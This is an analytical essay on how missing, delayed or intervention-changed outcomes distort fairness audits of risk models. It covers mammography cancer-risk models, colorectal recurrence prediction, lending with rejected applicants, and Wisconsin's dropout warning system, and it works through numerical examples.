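Most research on mammogram models measures how well they separate women who develop cancer from women who don't. *Current state of mammography-based artificial intelligence for future breast cancer risk prediction*, a systematic review of 41 studies, found that 40 had assessed this, while all 41 used past records and white women were the most represented group. The main comparisons by race and ethnicity are:

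| Model and place | Sample | Results by group |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai, Boston, 2021 | 25,855 mammograms, 588 followed by cancer | Concordance: White 0.75, Asian American 0.80, African American 0.71 |
| Mirai, Emory | 44,008 mammograms, 1,003 followed by cancer | True positive rate: White 40.0%, Black 33.9%. False positive rate: White 8.1%, Black 9.3% |
| Mirai, Chicago, 2023 | 6,435 mammograms from 2,096 women | No evidence of a difference by race |
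| British Columbia model, 2025 | 206,929 women, 4,168 with cancer | AUC: White 0.80, East Asian 0.77, South Asian 0.75, Indigenous 0.77 |
| Mirai, *JAMA Network Open*, 2026 | 123,091 mammograms from 67,019 women | AUC: White 0.70, Black 0.72, Asian 0.69, Hispanic 0.69 |

Similar AUCs say very little about testing. Let m be the share of women with an unrecorded cancer among those who count as cancer-free. If the model gives recorded and unrecorded cancers similar scores, then

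AUC in the records = (1 − m) × true AUC + m × 0.5

In the registry example, m is 20/9,820 (0.2%) in group A and 60/9,860 (0.6%) in group B. A true AUC of 0.75 would become 0.7495 in A and 0.7485 in B. Although the registry misses three times as many cancers in B, the AUCs differ by only 0.001, much less than the margin of error in any of these studies. If the missed cancers were mainly ones that the model also scores low, the model would look more accurate in B than it is.

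The samples in the original Boston data are too small to support a firm conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for African American patients runs from 0.55, barely better than guessing, to 0.90.

Yala and colleagues later tested Mirai at seven hospitals in five countries, including Emory in Atlanta. At Emory, the model caught about six fewer of every hundred cancers among Black patients than among White patients and gave Black patients slightly more false alarms, though the ASCO Post's *AI-Based Breast Cancer Risk Model* describes the results for the two groups as similar. A six-point gap would be of borderline statistical significance even if the 1,003 mammograms had been split evenly between the groups, and the evidence is weaker still because some of the mammograms came from the same women. If the model scores missed and recorded cancers alike, missed diagnoses alone would not explain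 the gap, because they would leave the true positive rate unchanged.

In *External Evaluation of a Mammography-based Deep Learning Model for Predicting Breast Cancer* (2023), Omoleye, Woodard and colleagues tested Mirai in Chicago on roughly equal numbers of Black and white women. The five-year AUC was only 0.65. This was a case-control study, so the researchers selected women with and without cancer separately. The share with cancer reflects this selection and cannot show whether one group's cancers go unrecorded more often. The researchers did not assess calibration.

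In one of their experiments, they replaced the images of the cancerous breast with mirror images of the healthy one. Allegretto reports in *AI model uses diverse data to predict breast cancer* that Mirai's AUC for predicting cancer within a year then fell to 0.51, about the same as guessing. Mirai therefore seems to detect early changes already in the breast. Whether such a change becomes a recorded cancer within five years depends partly on when the woman is next tested.

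The British Columbia study came closest to being able to detect a difference in testing. It had registry data, and Jiang and colleagues report that women in different ethnic groups returned for screening about equally often. But the study included only women who had attended screening at least once. Ethnicity was also missing for about 43% of them, and there were too few Black women for a separate analysis.

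Jiang and colleagues found good calibration at every level of risk for the whole population, but did not report it by ethnic group. Their counts imply that 2.3% of White and East Asian women had a recorded cancer, compared with 2.0% of South Asian and Indigenous women. Missed diagnoses could explain this difference, but so could age, length of follow-up or real differences in incidence. The Indigenous figure is based on 39 cancers. If doctors had found 70% of Indigenous women's cancers in time, finding 90% would have raised the number recorded to about 50, an increase that chance alone could easily produce.

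The *JAMA Network Open* study has similar limits. Recorded cancer rates were 1.0% among women with scores below 1.7%, 2.7% in the middle band, and 6.2% among women with scores above 3%, but these figures combine all groups. *Mammography Study Suggests Deep Learning Model Offers More Accurate Risk Stratification* (Hall, 2026) reports that more than 82% of the women were White. The study wasn't fully independent, since two of its authors, Lamb and Constance Lehman, had helped develop Mirai, and Lehman is chief executive of Clairity. None of the five studies could show whether doctors had missed a larger share of cancers in one group than in another.

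### Advanced cancers as a second outcome

When less testing causes doctors to miss early tumours, they record fewer cancers at first but find more later at an advanced stage, so an auditor could learn more by also measuring advanced cancers. Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction*, used data on 931,186 women to study a model that predicts cancers of stage II or higher. Among those with annual mammograms, doctors found an advanced cancer within a year in 0.083% of Black women and 0.040% of White women. Different screening intervals cannot explain this gap, because all of these women were screened annually, but slower follow-up of suspicious results might.

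When the study's model left out race, its predictions were 39% too low for Black women and 28% too high for Asian women. Including race made the average prediction match the recorded rate in every group, and it raised the share of Black women rated at intermediate or high risk from 24.1% to 58.5%. Matching a model to each group's recorded rate can therefore strongly affect who gets extra screening. If the outcome is any cancer, and missed diagnoses make one group's rate look low, the same adjustment takes screening away from women who need it. If the outcome is advanced cancer, late diagnosis raises the group's scores and brings it more screening.

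### Recurrence of colorectal cancer

Recurrence is harder to record than a first cancer. After surgery for colorectal cancer, doctors use scans and blood tests to look for its return, and a model of recurrence risk can help them decide how closely to watch each patient. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) tested such models on 4,230 patients in Southern California of Kaiser Permanente, an insurer that also runs hospitals. The patients had surgery between 2008 and 2013 and were followed until the end of 2018, for a median of 5.8 years.

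The researchers did not have a direct record of each recurrence. They inferred it from diagnosis codes and patterns of care associated with cancer that has spread, using a method that earlier studies had validated and that they checked in their own data. They then compared a model that excluded race and ethnicity with one that included them, and counted a three-year risk of 5% or more as high:

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander |
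|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,249 | 554 | 937 | 490 |
| Recorded recurrence within three years | 9.5% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| False negative rate, race excluded | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| False negative rate, race included | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| False positive rate, race excluded | 69.1% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 64.4% |
| False positive rate, race included | 64.1% | 74.9% | 75.7% | 81.9% |

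The model without race missed a larger share of recurrences in every minority group than among White patients. Including race reduced these misses and improved calibration for Black patients, but it widened the largest gap in false positive rates from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. Khor and colleagues consider the trade-off worthwhile because missing a recurrence does far more harm than an unnecessary test. By their measure of net benefit, though, closely monitoring every Hispanic patient would have been better than using either model.

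All of these rates count only recurrences that someone found and treated. If a patient misses scans, a recurrence may enter the records after the three years have passed, or never. Khor and colleagues acknowledge that errors in identifying recurrence could affect the measured bias, and that the size and direction of the effect are unknown. If minority patients had fewer scans, the true difference in recurrence would be larger than the recorded one, and even the model that includes race would underestimate their risk. For Black and White patients to have the same true rate, the records would have to omit about 31% of White patients' recurrences and none of Black patients', which seems unlikely because all the patients belonged to the same health system.

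The error rates are less certain than the difference in recurrence. The 490 Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients had about 61 recorded recurrences, so the fall in their false negative rate from 10.0% to 1.6% means the second model missed one patient instead of six. If six of the patients it rated as low risk had recurrences that were never recorded, its false negative rate would rise to about 10%.

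## Loans whose repayment is unknown for years

When a bank rejects a loan application, no later record can show whether the applicant would have repaid, whereas a cancer that doctors miss may still enter the records later. As in the medical cases, lenders also wait years for outcomes. A three-year loan made in December 2026, for example, runs until December 2029.

These gaps need different treatment. An approved loan that has not matured is right-censored, so the auditor can wait for its outcome or use weights like those used for heart risk. Waiting does not help with rejected applicants. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) calls such data selectively labelled, because the decision-makers' choices determine which outcomes anyone can observe. Its example is bail, where only defendants whom a judge releases can fail to return to court. The problem makes it harder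 to replace a lending system, because the data for judging the new system come from the old one (D'Amour, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, 2025).

### Approval rates as a fallback

Approval rates require no repayment data, cover every applicant and are available immediately. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) report in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* that the most common fairness test for lending algorithms is the adverse impact ratio, which is often one group's approval rate divided by another's. This is demographic parity expressed as a ratio. American mortgage records suit this test. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) explain in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* that the public file lists the race, ethnicity and gender of both approved and denied applicants, but not whether borrowers repaid.

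A low approval rate may simply mean that fewer people in a group could repay. A better comparison would be the approval rate among people who would repay, which is the true positive rate if approval counts as the flag and repayment as the event. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups apply for a loan:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 400 |
| Approved and repaid | 570 | 372 |
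| Repayment rate among approved applicants | 95% | 93% |
| Rejected | 400 | 600 |
| Approval rate among people who would repay, if no rejected applicant would | 570/570 = 100% | 372/372 = 100% |
| The same rate, if every rejected applicant would repay | 570/970 = 58.8% | 372/972 = 38.3% |

The lender approves 40% of applicants in B and 60% in A, an adverse impact ratio of 0.67, which looks bad for B. The true positive rate is 570/(570 + x) in A and 372/(372 + y) in B, where x and y are the unknown numbers of rejected applicants who would have repaid. If none of the rejected applicants in A would have repaid and all of those in B would have, the rates are 100% in A and 38.3% in B. In the opposite case, they are 58.8% in A and 100% in B, so it is impossible to tell from the data which group has the lower true positive rate.

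The false positive rate, here the share approved among people who would default, is even less certain. It lies between 7.0% and 100% in A and between 4.5% and 100% in B. Only the positive predictive values, 95% in A and 93% in B, are known, because they depend only on approved applicants.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

Most lenders would accept that rejected applicants are no more likely to repay than approved ones. Under that assumption, the lowest possible true positive rates rise to 60% in A and 40% in B, the groups' overall approval rates. If the auditor also assumes that at least half of the rejected applicants in each group would repay, the highest possible rates fall to 74.0% and 55.4%. The ranges no longer overlap, so applicants who would repay are less likely to be approved in B than in A.

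An assumption about how much the groups differ can be enough to show which is worse served. B is worse served unless its rejected applicants would repay at less than about 44% of the rate of A's. For example, if 60% of A's rejected applicants would repay, the true positive rates would be equal only if 26% of B's would. An auditor who finds such a large difference implausible can conclude that B is worse served without knowing either repayment rate.

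Lenders often go further and estimate the missing outcomes, a practice called reject inference. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, do this from approved loans under two conditions like those for censoring weights: approval must be unrelated to repayment among people with the same recorded characteristics, and everyone must have some chance of approval. The repayment rate of approved applicants with characteristics X then applies to rejected applicants with the same X:

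P(would repay | X) = P(repaid | X, approved)

Suppose in group A the lender approved 500 of 600 applicants with high credit scores, of whom 98% repaid, and 100 of 400 with low scores, of whom 80% repaid. Applying these rates to the rejected applicants gives 98 + 240 = 338 who would have repaid, and a true positive rate of 570/908, or 62.8%. But loan officers may have approved the low-scoring applicants who had steady jobs, and the data do not record employment. If only 40% of the rejected low-scoring applicants would have repaid, the true positive rate is 72.3%.

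The second condition fails if the lender has a strict cut-off. If it never approves anyone with a credit score below 550, it has no repayment records for such people, and its data can't be used to estimate how they would repay. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* warns that standard corrections for selection often fail with selective labels, even when no unrecorded factor is involved.

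Coston and colleagues tested reject inference with 7,414 applications for personal loans from Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had funded 44.9% of them. Nobody could know whether the other applicants would have repaid, so the researchers simulated both funding decisions and defaults, using patterns in the real data. They then compared average predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged regions and everyone else. The disparities looked smaller among funded applicants than among all applicants. Models that used reject inference also ranked applicants better than models trained on funded loans alone. However, the test favoured reject inference because the simulated decisions and defaults depended only on recorded characteristics, so the first condition held by design.

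### Approving some applicants at random

A lender can estimate how many rejected applicants would have repaid by lending to a random sample of them. Suppose it lends to 100 rejected applicants from each group, and 60 repay in group A and 50 in group B. This suggests that 240 of A's 400 rejected applicants and 300 of B's 600 would have repaid. The original policy's true positive rates are then about 70% for A and 55% for B, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 67% to 74% and 51% to 61%. The intervals do not overlap, which is evidence that the rate is higher in A. The original 1,000 loans could not provide this evidence because none went to rejected applicants.

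It would also produce 90 defaults, which cost the lender money and damage the borrowers' credit records. The auditor would still have to wait for the loans to mature. A cheaper method is possible when applications reach loan officers more or less at random and one officer approves nearly everyone. The repayment rate among that officer's borrowers is then close to the rate among all applicants. Few lenders are likely to employ such an officer, and fully automated lenders have none.

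Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, study lenders that keep updating their policy as repayments come in. They show that the gap in true positive rates between groups is always zero if the lender calculates it only among approved applicants. Because all of these applicants were approved, the rate is 100% in both groups, and a system that learns to be fair from these data has no gap to correct.

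The lender could instead use a model to predict the missing outcomes, but errors in the predictions then distort the measured disparity. Let r be the share of a group that the lender rejects, and ε the average error among those people, meaning the predicted repayment rate minus the true one. Let q be the share of the whole group recorded or predicted as repaying. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that

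observed true positive rate = actual true positive rate × (1 − r × ε/q)

Suppose the model's predictions are accurate for A, but it predicts that 150 of B's rejected applicants would repay when 300 would. Then r = 0.6, ε = −0.25 and q = 0.522, and B's rate appears to be 71.3% instead of 55.4%. The estimates no longer show the actual gap of 15 percentage points, because the model counts many creditworthy people in B as likely defaulters whom the lender was right to reject.

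To limit such errors, their method rewards the lender for approving some applicants whose repayment is uncertain, and so learning about people it would otherwise reject. In a simulation based on American credit scores, four existing methods (three of which could take fairness into account) produced gaps in true positive rates of 30 to 41 percentage points. The new method kept the gap to 5 points or less, about as small as the gap from a method given every applicant's true outcome.

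The improvement cost the lender money. The lender started with 1,000 units and averaged 1,246 over the simulation with the new method, compared with 1,625 with the method designed only for profit. The guarantees hold only if every type of rejected applicant had some earlier chance of approval. A version that always rejected applicants with less than a 25% chance of approval broke this condition, but still kept the gap to 5 points in the lending simulation.

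### An audit of 79,251 personal loans

In an audit published in December 2025, Coots and colleagues examined whether borrowers paid a fair price, rather than who should have been approved. They studied 79,251 three-year loans that a large American online lending platform made in 2019. Software made every approval and pricing decision, without using race or gender. The loans ran until 2022, and the audit appeared about six years after the lending decisions.

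American lenders generally may not collect applicants' race for loans other than mortgages, so the platform estimated it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial or ethnic group. It estimated gender from first names. A borrower with a 70% probability of being Black counted as 0.7 of a Black borrower in the results. This method mixes people from different groups, and Coots and colleagues note that it may make disparities look considerably smaller than they are.

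The main outcome was the lender's annual return, calculated from the money paid out and received each month. If a lender prices risk correctly, it should earn about the same return from every group, because riskier borrowers pay more interest. A lower return from one group suggests that the group received better terms than its risk justified.

| Borrowers | Estimated number | Default rate | Average interest rate (APR) | Lender's annual return |
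|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 38,070 | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 8,234 | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| Hispanic | 14,982 | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Asian | 4,795 | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Women | 31,383 | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Men | 34,375 | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |

The returns for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers all fall within the range shown. Black borrowers paid higher interest than White borrowers on average, but the difference did not cover their higher default rate. Women defaulted less often than men but paid almost the same interest. By this test, the pricing favoured Black borrowers and men.

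Default rates alone would not have shown this. Suppose a bank approves everyone with a default risk below 10%. If most approved applicants in one group have a 2% risk and most in another have an 8% risk, the groups' default rates will differ even though the bank applies the same rule to both. Comparing returns avoids much of this problem because riskier borrowers are charged more interest. This lender aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, but that would have made loans to Black borrowers and men more profitable.

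Coots and colleagues could not see the lender's risk score, so they built one from the same information. Their score underestimated default risk for Black borrowers and slightly overestimated it for women, which would explain at least part of the difference in returns. Adding race and gender corrected the calibration but hardly changed how well the model ranked borrowers (AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.667). But they estimate that the corrected model would lower the approval rate for Black applicants by about three percentage points and raise their average interest rate by 0.8 points. Using it would also break the ban on using race and gender in lending decisions.

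An auditor can use funded loans to measure repayment rates, calibration and returns among the people who borrowed. The auditor can also see how those borrowers would have fared under a stricter approval rule by leaving out the loans it would have refused. But funded loans cannot show whether the lender wrongly rejected people. Coots and colleagues give the example of a lender that turns away minority applicants at random and offers fair terms to the rest. In the two-group example, rejecting a random half of the 400 people approved in B would leave about 186 of 200 repaying, so the repayment rate would still be 93%.

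Approved applicants leave no repayment record if they decline the loan. In a second dataset from the same platform, covering applications from 2021 to 2023, only 14.7% of approved applicants accepted their offer. The gaps in return might therefore have arisen because some groups were better at refusing expensive loans. Coots and colleagues estimated what the returns would have been if everyone had accepted the first loan they requested, and found a similar pattern, but this required predicting outcomes for people who had not borrowed.

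Fang and colleagues trained a model on American mortgages and treated borrowers it rated as high risk as if a lender had rejected them. Among these borrowers, women had to change their finances more than men to gain approval, even when the model approved both groups at equal rates. But everyone in the sample had received a mortgage, and women whom lenders actually rejected could have been closer to approval or further from it.

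### Early missed payments and the pandemic

Fang and colleagues studied 30-year mortgages from 2018, the last of which will mature in 2048. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days behind within two years. Shorter horizons are common for other loans. Coston and colleagues had data on defaults only for the first five months, when 2.0% of funded loans, or about 67, defaulted. If default rates were equal across regions, only about 13 of those loans would come from disadvantaged regions.

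A missed payment in the first few months is an even earlier signal. Like any surrogate, it is a fair substitute for default only if it leads to default equally often in every group. It may not, because seasonal workers may miss a payment in winter and catch up in summer, while salaried workers may pay on time for years and default only after losing their jobs.

The pandemic made these signals harder to interpret. In March 2020, the CARES Act allowed Americans with federally backed mortgages to pause their payments. Many mortgages made in 2018 were then still in their two-year outcome period. A borrower who paused payments with permission could appear in mortgage records as 90 days behind. Credit reports could show the same borrower as up to date, because the Act restricted how lenders reported such pauses.

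In Fang and colleagues' sample, 6.91% of women and 6.83% of men had a recorded default. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) reports rates of 0.83% to 0.89% for mortgages made in 2015 and 2016, whose outcomes were complete before the pandemic. The samples and outcome periods differ, but payment pauses probably explain much of the eightfold difference. The paper warns that the relief changed how lenders recorded financial distress. *Life after (Soft) Default* (2023), however, notes that several studies found no large effect of the pandemic on credit outcomes by June 2020, partly because of the Act.

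Payment pauses could also hide a difference between women and men. If pauses accounted for 60% of women's recorded defaults and 40% of men's, the default rates without them would be 2.8% for women and 4.1% for men. The equal overall default rates therefore do not show that women and men had equal difficulty repaying.

The gap an audit finds also depends on how long it follows the loans. *On the Convergence of Credit Risk in Current Consumer Automobile Loans* (2022) tracked 58,118 car loans from 2017 month by month. Around the fortieth month, in spring 2020, defaults jumped among borrowers with poor credit but barely changed among those with good credit. If one group had more borrowers with poor credit, a 48-month audit would have found a larger gap than one that stopped after 36 months, partly because of an event that no lender could have predicted in 2017.

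The 2019 personal loans were also exposed to the pandemic, since most had about two to three years left when it began. Returns are calculated from cash received, so they depend less than default rates on how a lender labels a missed payment. But a payment pause still delays that cash, and government support may have helped some groups of borrowers more than others.

### How a loan changes the borrower

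An audit in 2029 of loans made in 2026 measures the fairness of decisions that are already three years old. By then, the loans will have improved the credit records of borrowers who repaid and damaged those of borrowers who defaulted, while rejected applicants may have experienced neither effect. When borrowers and rejected applicants apply again, the same approval rule can produce a different disparity between groups.

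Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, a paper from November, model this second process. Let α be an applicant's chance of repaying, g the number of points that repayment adds to their credit score, and l the number that default takes away. If rejection leaves the score unchanged, approval changes it on average by

α × g − (1 − α) × l

Suppose repayment adds 50 points to an applicant's score and default subtracts 150. Approval raises the applicant's expected score only if their chance of repaying is above 75%. If the lender loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it breaks even at 80%. An applicant with a 78% chance is slightly unprofitable today, but approval would raise their score by an average of 6 points. For an applicant with a 60% chance, approval would lower the score by an average of 30 points, so approving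 more people in a disadvantaged group can harm them.

The argument depends most on applicants just below the lender's break-even point. Those who repay become better customers, and the profit on their next loans can exceed the small expected loss on the first. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, when a lender gives fairness little or no weight, there is a fairer policy that would be at least as good for both the lender and the worse-off group, and better for one of them, once borrowers' scores have changed. They found this pattern in American credit-score data for Black and white consumers, using rules they supplied for how scores change.

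A lender can gain without making borrowers better off. If it judges itself by how accurately it separates good risks from bad ones, defaults can help it, because borrowers whose scores fall sharply are easier to classify. The model also assumes that people with the same score and group have the same chance of repaying, whether they earned that score through a loan or had it from the start.

*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) models loans that affect borrowers' wealth and their willingness to apply again. A simulated lender that aimed for equal true positive rates met that target early and then behaved much like one that pursued profit alone. It never lent to between 15% and 26% of each group, and women gradually stopped applying. A lender that aimed for equal wealth lent to nearly everyone and earned two-thirds of the maximum profit. The simulation makes generous lending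 look safer than it is, because borrowers gain wealth when they repay and lose none when they default.

A real lender's approval rates and repayment records would both leave out the women who stopped applying. If the lender would have rejected most of them, the approval rate for women would rise as fewer women applied.

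## School dropout warnings and outcomes changed by intervention

A warning that a pupil may drop out is meant to change the outcome it predicts. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which estimated how likely middle-grade pupils were to finish high school on time. PBS Wisconsin reported that the department made these predictions "in order to change course in the present". If this succeeds, pupils who were expected to drop out graduate, and their warnings look like mistakes.

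The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* describes a system that gave pupils in grades 6 to 9, aged roughly 11 to 15, a score from 0 to 100 for their estimated chance of graduating within four years of entering high school. The system counted a pupil who needed a fifth year to graduate the same as one who dropped out. It calculated the score from the previous year's attendance, suspensions, school moves and test results, along with the pupil's school and characteristics such as race and family income. Each score had a margin of error, usually about three points. The system labelled pupils high risk if their score plus the margin was below 78.5, low risk if their score minus the margin was above 78.5, and moderate risk otherwise. About 11% of pupils were high risk and 6% moderate.

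### Six years from warning to outcome

The last full school year of DEWS was 2022–23, and its youngest pupils should graduate in 2029. Official results take some months more. Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Wisconsin's on-time graduation rates climb to record high* (2026) announced the results for the class of 2025 on 5 March 2026. On the same schedule, the outcomes of pupils scored in 2022–23 will become known as follows:

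| Grade in 2022–23 | On-time graduation | Official results |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2026 | Early 2027 |
| 8 | 2027 | Early 2028 |
| 7 | 2028 | Early 2029 |
| 6 | 2029 | Early 2030 |

Most Wisconsin dropouts leave in grade 11 or 12, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's 2015 fact sheet *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*, so a shorter horizon would miss most of them.

The model also changes while an auditor waits for outcomes. Each year the department trained a new model for each grade on the five most recent cohorts with known outcomes. The grade 8 model for 2020–21 was trained on pupils who had been in grade 8 between 2011–12 and 2015–16. The pupils it scored belonged to the class of 2025, so official results for them arrived more than two years after DEWS had closed. The pandemic had cancelled the 2020 state exams, so the department used these pupils' grade 6 test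 scores in place of grade 7 scores. An audit of the newest complete cohort would therefore describe a model that the department had built to work around missing test scores and used for one year.

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. In a letter to school districts, it called this a pause while it explored tools that would better meet the needs of staff and pupils. In August 2026, its website still carried a notice that the scores were unavailable and their future was under evaluation.

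### False alarms and priority for help

Six months before the withdrawal, the American news organisation The Markup published an investigation of DEWS. Its *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) reports that when DEWS predicted that a pupil would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time, and significantly more often for Black and Hispanic pupils than for White ones. The reporters examined unpublished research by the department and say the department had known since 2021 that the predictions were unfair. An analysis in 2021 would have had official outcomes only up to the class of 2020, which was in grade 8 in 2015–16.

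The three-quarters figure sounds worse than it is. A high-risk label meant that a pupil's estimated chance of graduating was below 78.5%, so many pupils with the label were expected to graduate. If pupils with a score of 70 graduate 70% of the time, 70% of their warnings are "wrong" even though their scores are exactly right. But teachers could easily misread the label, and educators told The Markup they had received little training in how the system worked.

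In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined the grade 8 scores of about 215,000 pupils from the four cohorts between 2013–14 and 2016–17, the only ones with both scores and outcomes at the time. Four full cohorts would have about 260,000 pupils. The missing sixth probably includes pupils who left the state's schools and pupils whose records from the previous year were too incomplete to produce a score. Both groups may be at unusually high risk of dropping out.

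Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk and just under 70% of high-risk pupils. The AUC was 0.80, lower than the 0.86 that earlier work on DEWS had estimated. The scores underestimated the chance of graduating for everyone, but especially for White pupils. An 80% graduation rate corresponded to a score of around 35 for White pupils and around 60 for non-White pupils. A school that helped the pupils with the lowest scores first would therefore put White pupils ahead of non-White pupils with the same real risk.

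This seems to contradict The Markup, because at a given score a warning was more likely to be false for a White pupil. The findings are compatible if The Markup's racial comparison concerns the false positive rate, the share of eventual graduates who had received a warning. Suppose 940 of 1,000 White pupils graduate and 60 receive warnings, 45 of them falsely. Then 75% of the warnings are false, but only 4.8% of graduates (45 of 940) received one. If 800 of 1,000 non-White pupils graduate and 300 receive warnings, 195 of them falsely, then 65% of the warnings are false, but 24.4% of graduates (195 of 800) received one. As with COMPAS, which group the errors seem to burden more depends on the denominator, and it also matters whether a warning brings stigma or help.

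### Did the warnings raise graduation rates?

To estimate the effect of a high-risk label, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. Pupils with scores just either side of the 78.5 cut-off are nearly alike, but only those below it get the label and the priority that goes with it. Among 1,888 pupils within one point of the cut-off, in districts that looked at the scores at least once a year, the label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). The estimate fell to 2.4 percentage points when the researchers included pupils within two points of the cut-off.

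The Markup, which saw the findings before publication, reported that DEWS had no effect on the graduation of high-risk pupils. The evidence does not establish this, because it is consistent with both no benefit and a large one. This uncertainty matters legally in the United States, where a government needs a compelling reason to treat people differently by race. García Mathewson (2023), in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, describes civil rights lawyers' argument that preventing dropout counts as a compelling reason only if the system does prevent it.

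Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on all their data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test results, budgets and local incomes. Of the 11% of pupils rated most at risk by the full model, 61% graduated, compared with 68% for the school-only model. The researchers argue that help that raised each pupil's chance of graduating by about five percentage points would achieve as much in either group, because neither contains many pupils who are certain to graduate anyway.

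How the full model compares with the school-only model depends on how the help works. If help halved each pupil's risk, it would prevent 19.5 failures to graduate on time per 100 pupils chosen by the full model, and 16 per 100 chosen by the school-only model. The school-only model also misses struggling pupils in good schools, but it doesn't need pupils' race or disciplinary records, and it points towards remedies such as smaller classes. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of the state's dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues warn that the result may not hold in less segregated places.

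### When help makes a warning look wrong

In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 100 flagged pupils, 60% of whom would drop out without help. Help halves a pupil's risk of dropping out, but half of the flagged pupils in group A get it, compared with only a tenth in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged pupils | 100 | 100 |
| Would drop out without help | 60 | 60 |
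| Receive help | 50 | 10 |
| Drop out despite help | 50 × 30% = 15 | 10 × 30% = 3 |
| Drop out without having had help | 50 × 60% = 30 | 90 × 60% = 54 |
| Drop out in total | 45 | 57 |

An auditor would report a positive predictive value of 45% in A and 57% in B. The records include every pupil and every outcome is correct, but the warnings look less accurate for A only because schools did more for A's pupils.

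Retraining can make this error harmful. A model retrained on these outcomes that could distinguish the groups would estimate the risk at 45% in A and 57% in B. If schools helped only pupils above 50%, everyone in A would lose the help that had lowered their risk, and it would return to 60%. DEWS was retrained every year on recorded outcomes, so any success it had would have affected later scores in this way.

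A warning can also make things worse. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Maurice Newton, a Black pupil near Milwaukee, argues that the "high risk" label does nothing to motivate pupils who are already struggling. Middle schools in Racine once used DEWS to choose pupils for a programme that included sending disruptive pupils to a separate classroom. If the label discourages pupils and more of them drop out as a result, the measured accuracy of the warnings goes up.

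### Judging warnings by the outcome without help

Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, propose judging predictions by what would have happened without intervention. Let H = 1 if a pupil receives help. Let Y⁰ be the pupil's outcome without help and Y¹ the outcome with it, where 1 means dropping out. The records contain only one of the two:

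Y = H × Y¹ + (1 − H) × Y⁰

The fairness measures keep their form, with Y⁰ in place of Y. Equal positive predictive values, for example, now require

P(Y⁰ = 1 | D = 1, G = a) = P(Y⁰ = 1 | D = 1, G = b)

In the example, both sides are 60%, so the warnings are equally reliable. The schools' response may still be unfair, because B's pupils received a fifth as much help as A's. An auditor has to check that separately by comparing who was helped and how much they benefited.

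Nobody can observe Y⁰ for a pupil who received help, so the auditor must estimate it from similar pupils who received none. This requires the same two conditions as reject inference for loans: among pupils with the same recorded characteristics, receiving help must be unrelated to Y⁰, and every pupil must have had some chance of receiving no help. Coston and colleagues also assume that helping one pupil does not change another's outcome.

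One way to make the estimate is to weight the pupils without help, as censoring weights do for people who stay in the records. In A, each of the 50 counts twice, and their 30 dropouts become 60. Coston and colleagues prefer a doubly robust estimate, which combines weighting with a model of risk. If s is a pupil's predicted risk without help and π their chance of receiving help, the estimate for that pupil is

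s + (1 − H)/(1 − π) × (Y − s)

Suppose the risk model wrongly gives everyone in A a 50% risk. The first term adds up to 50 dropouts. Among the 50 pupils without help, 30 dropped out, 5 more than the 25 the model predicted. Doubling that difference adds 10, which gives the correct total of 60. The estimate is right if either the risk model or the model of who gets help is right.

Neither model can correct for something the records omit. For example, counsellors may know about trouble at home and help the pupils who need it most. If the 50 pupils they reached in A had a 70% risk and the other 50 had a 50% risk, the estimate for A would be 50% instead of the true 60%, and the warnings would again look worse for A than for B.

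Coston and colleagues tested the approach on more than 30,000 calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The intervention was an investigation of the family, and the outcome was another call within six months. They trained one model on all recorded outcomes and another only on calls the county had not investigated. The second model seemed poorly calibrated by race when they compared its predictions with recorded outcomes, because the county was more likely to investigate calls about Black families, and investigation reduced the risk of another call. When they used estimates of what would have happened without an investigation, the second model was well calibrated for both races, while the first underestimated risk for both.

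That conclusion depends on the same assumptions as the second model, but a separate check supports it. If the county had investigated only the half of calls that the first model scored highest, it would have missed nearly half of the cases serious enough for it to remove a child from home, compared with 27% using the second model's scores.

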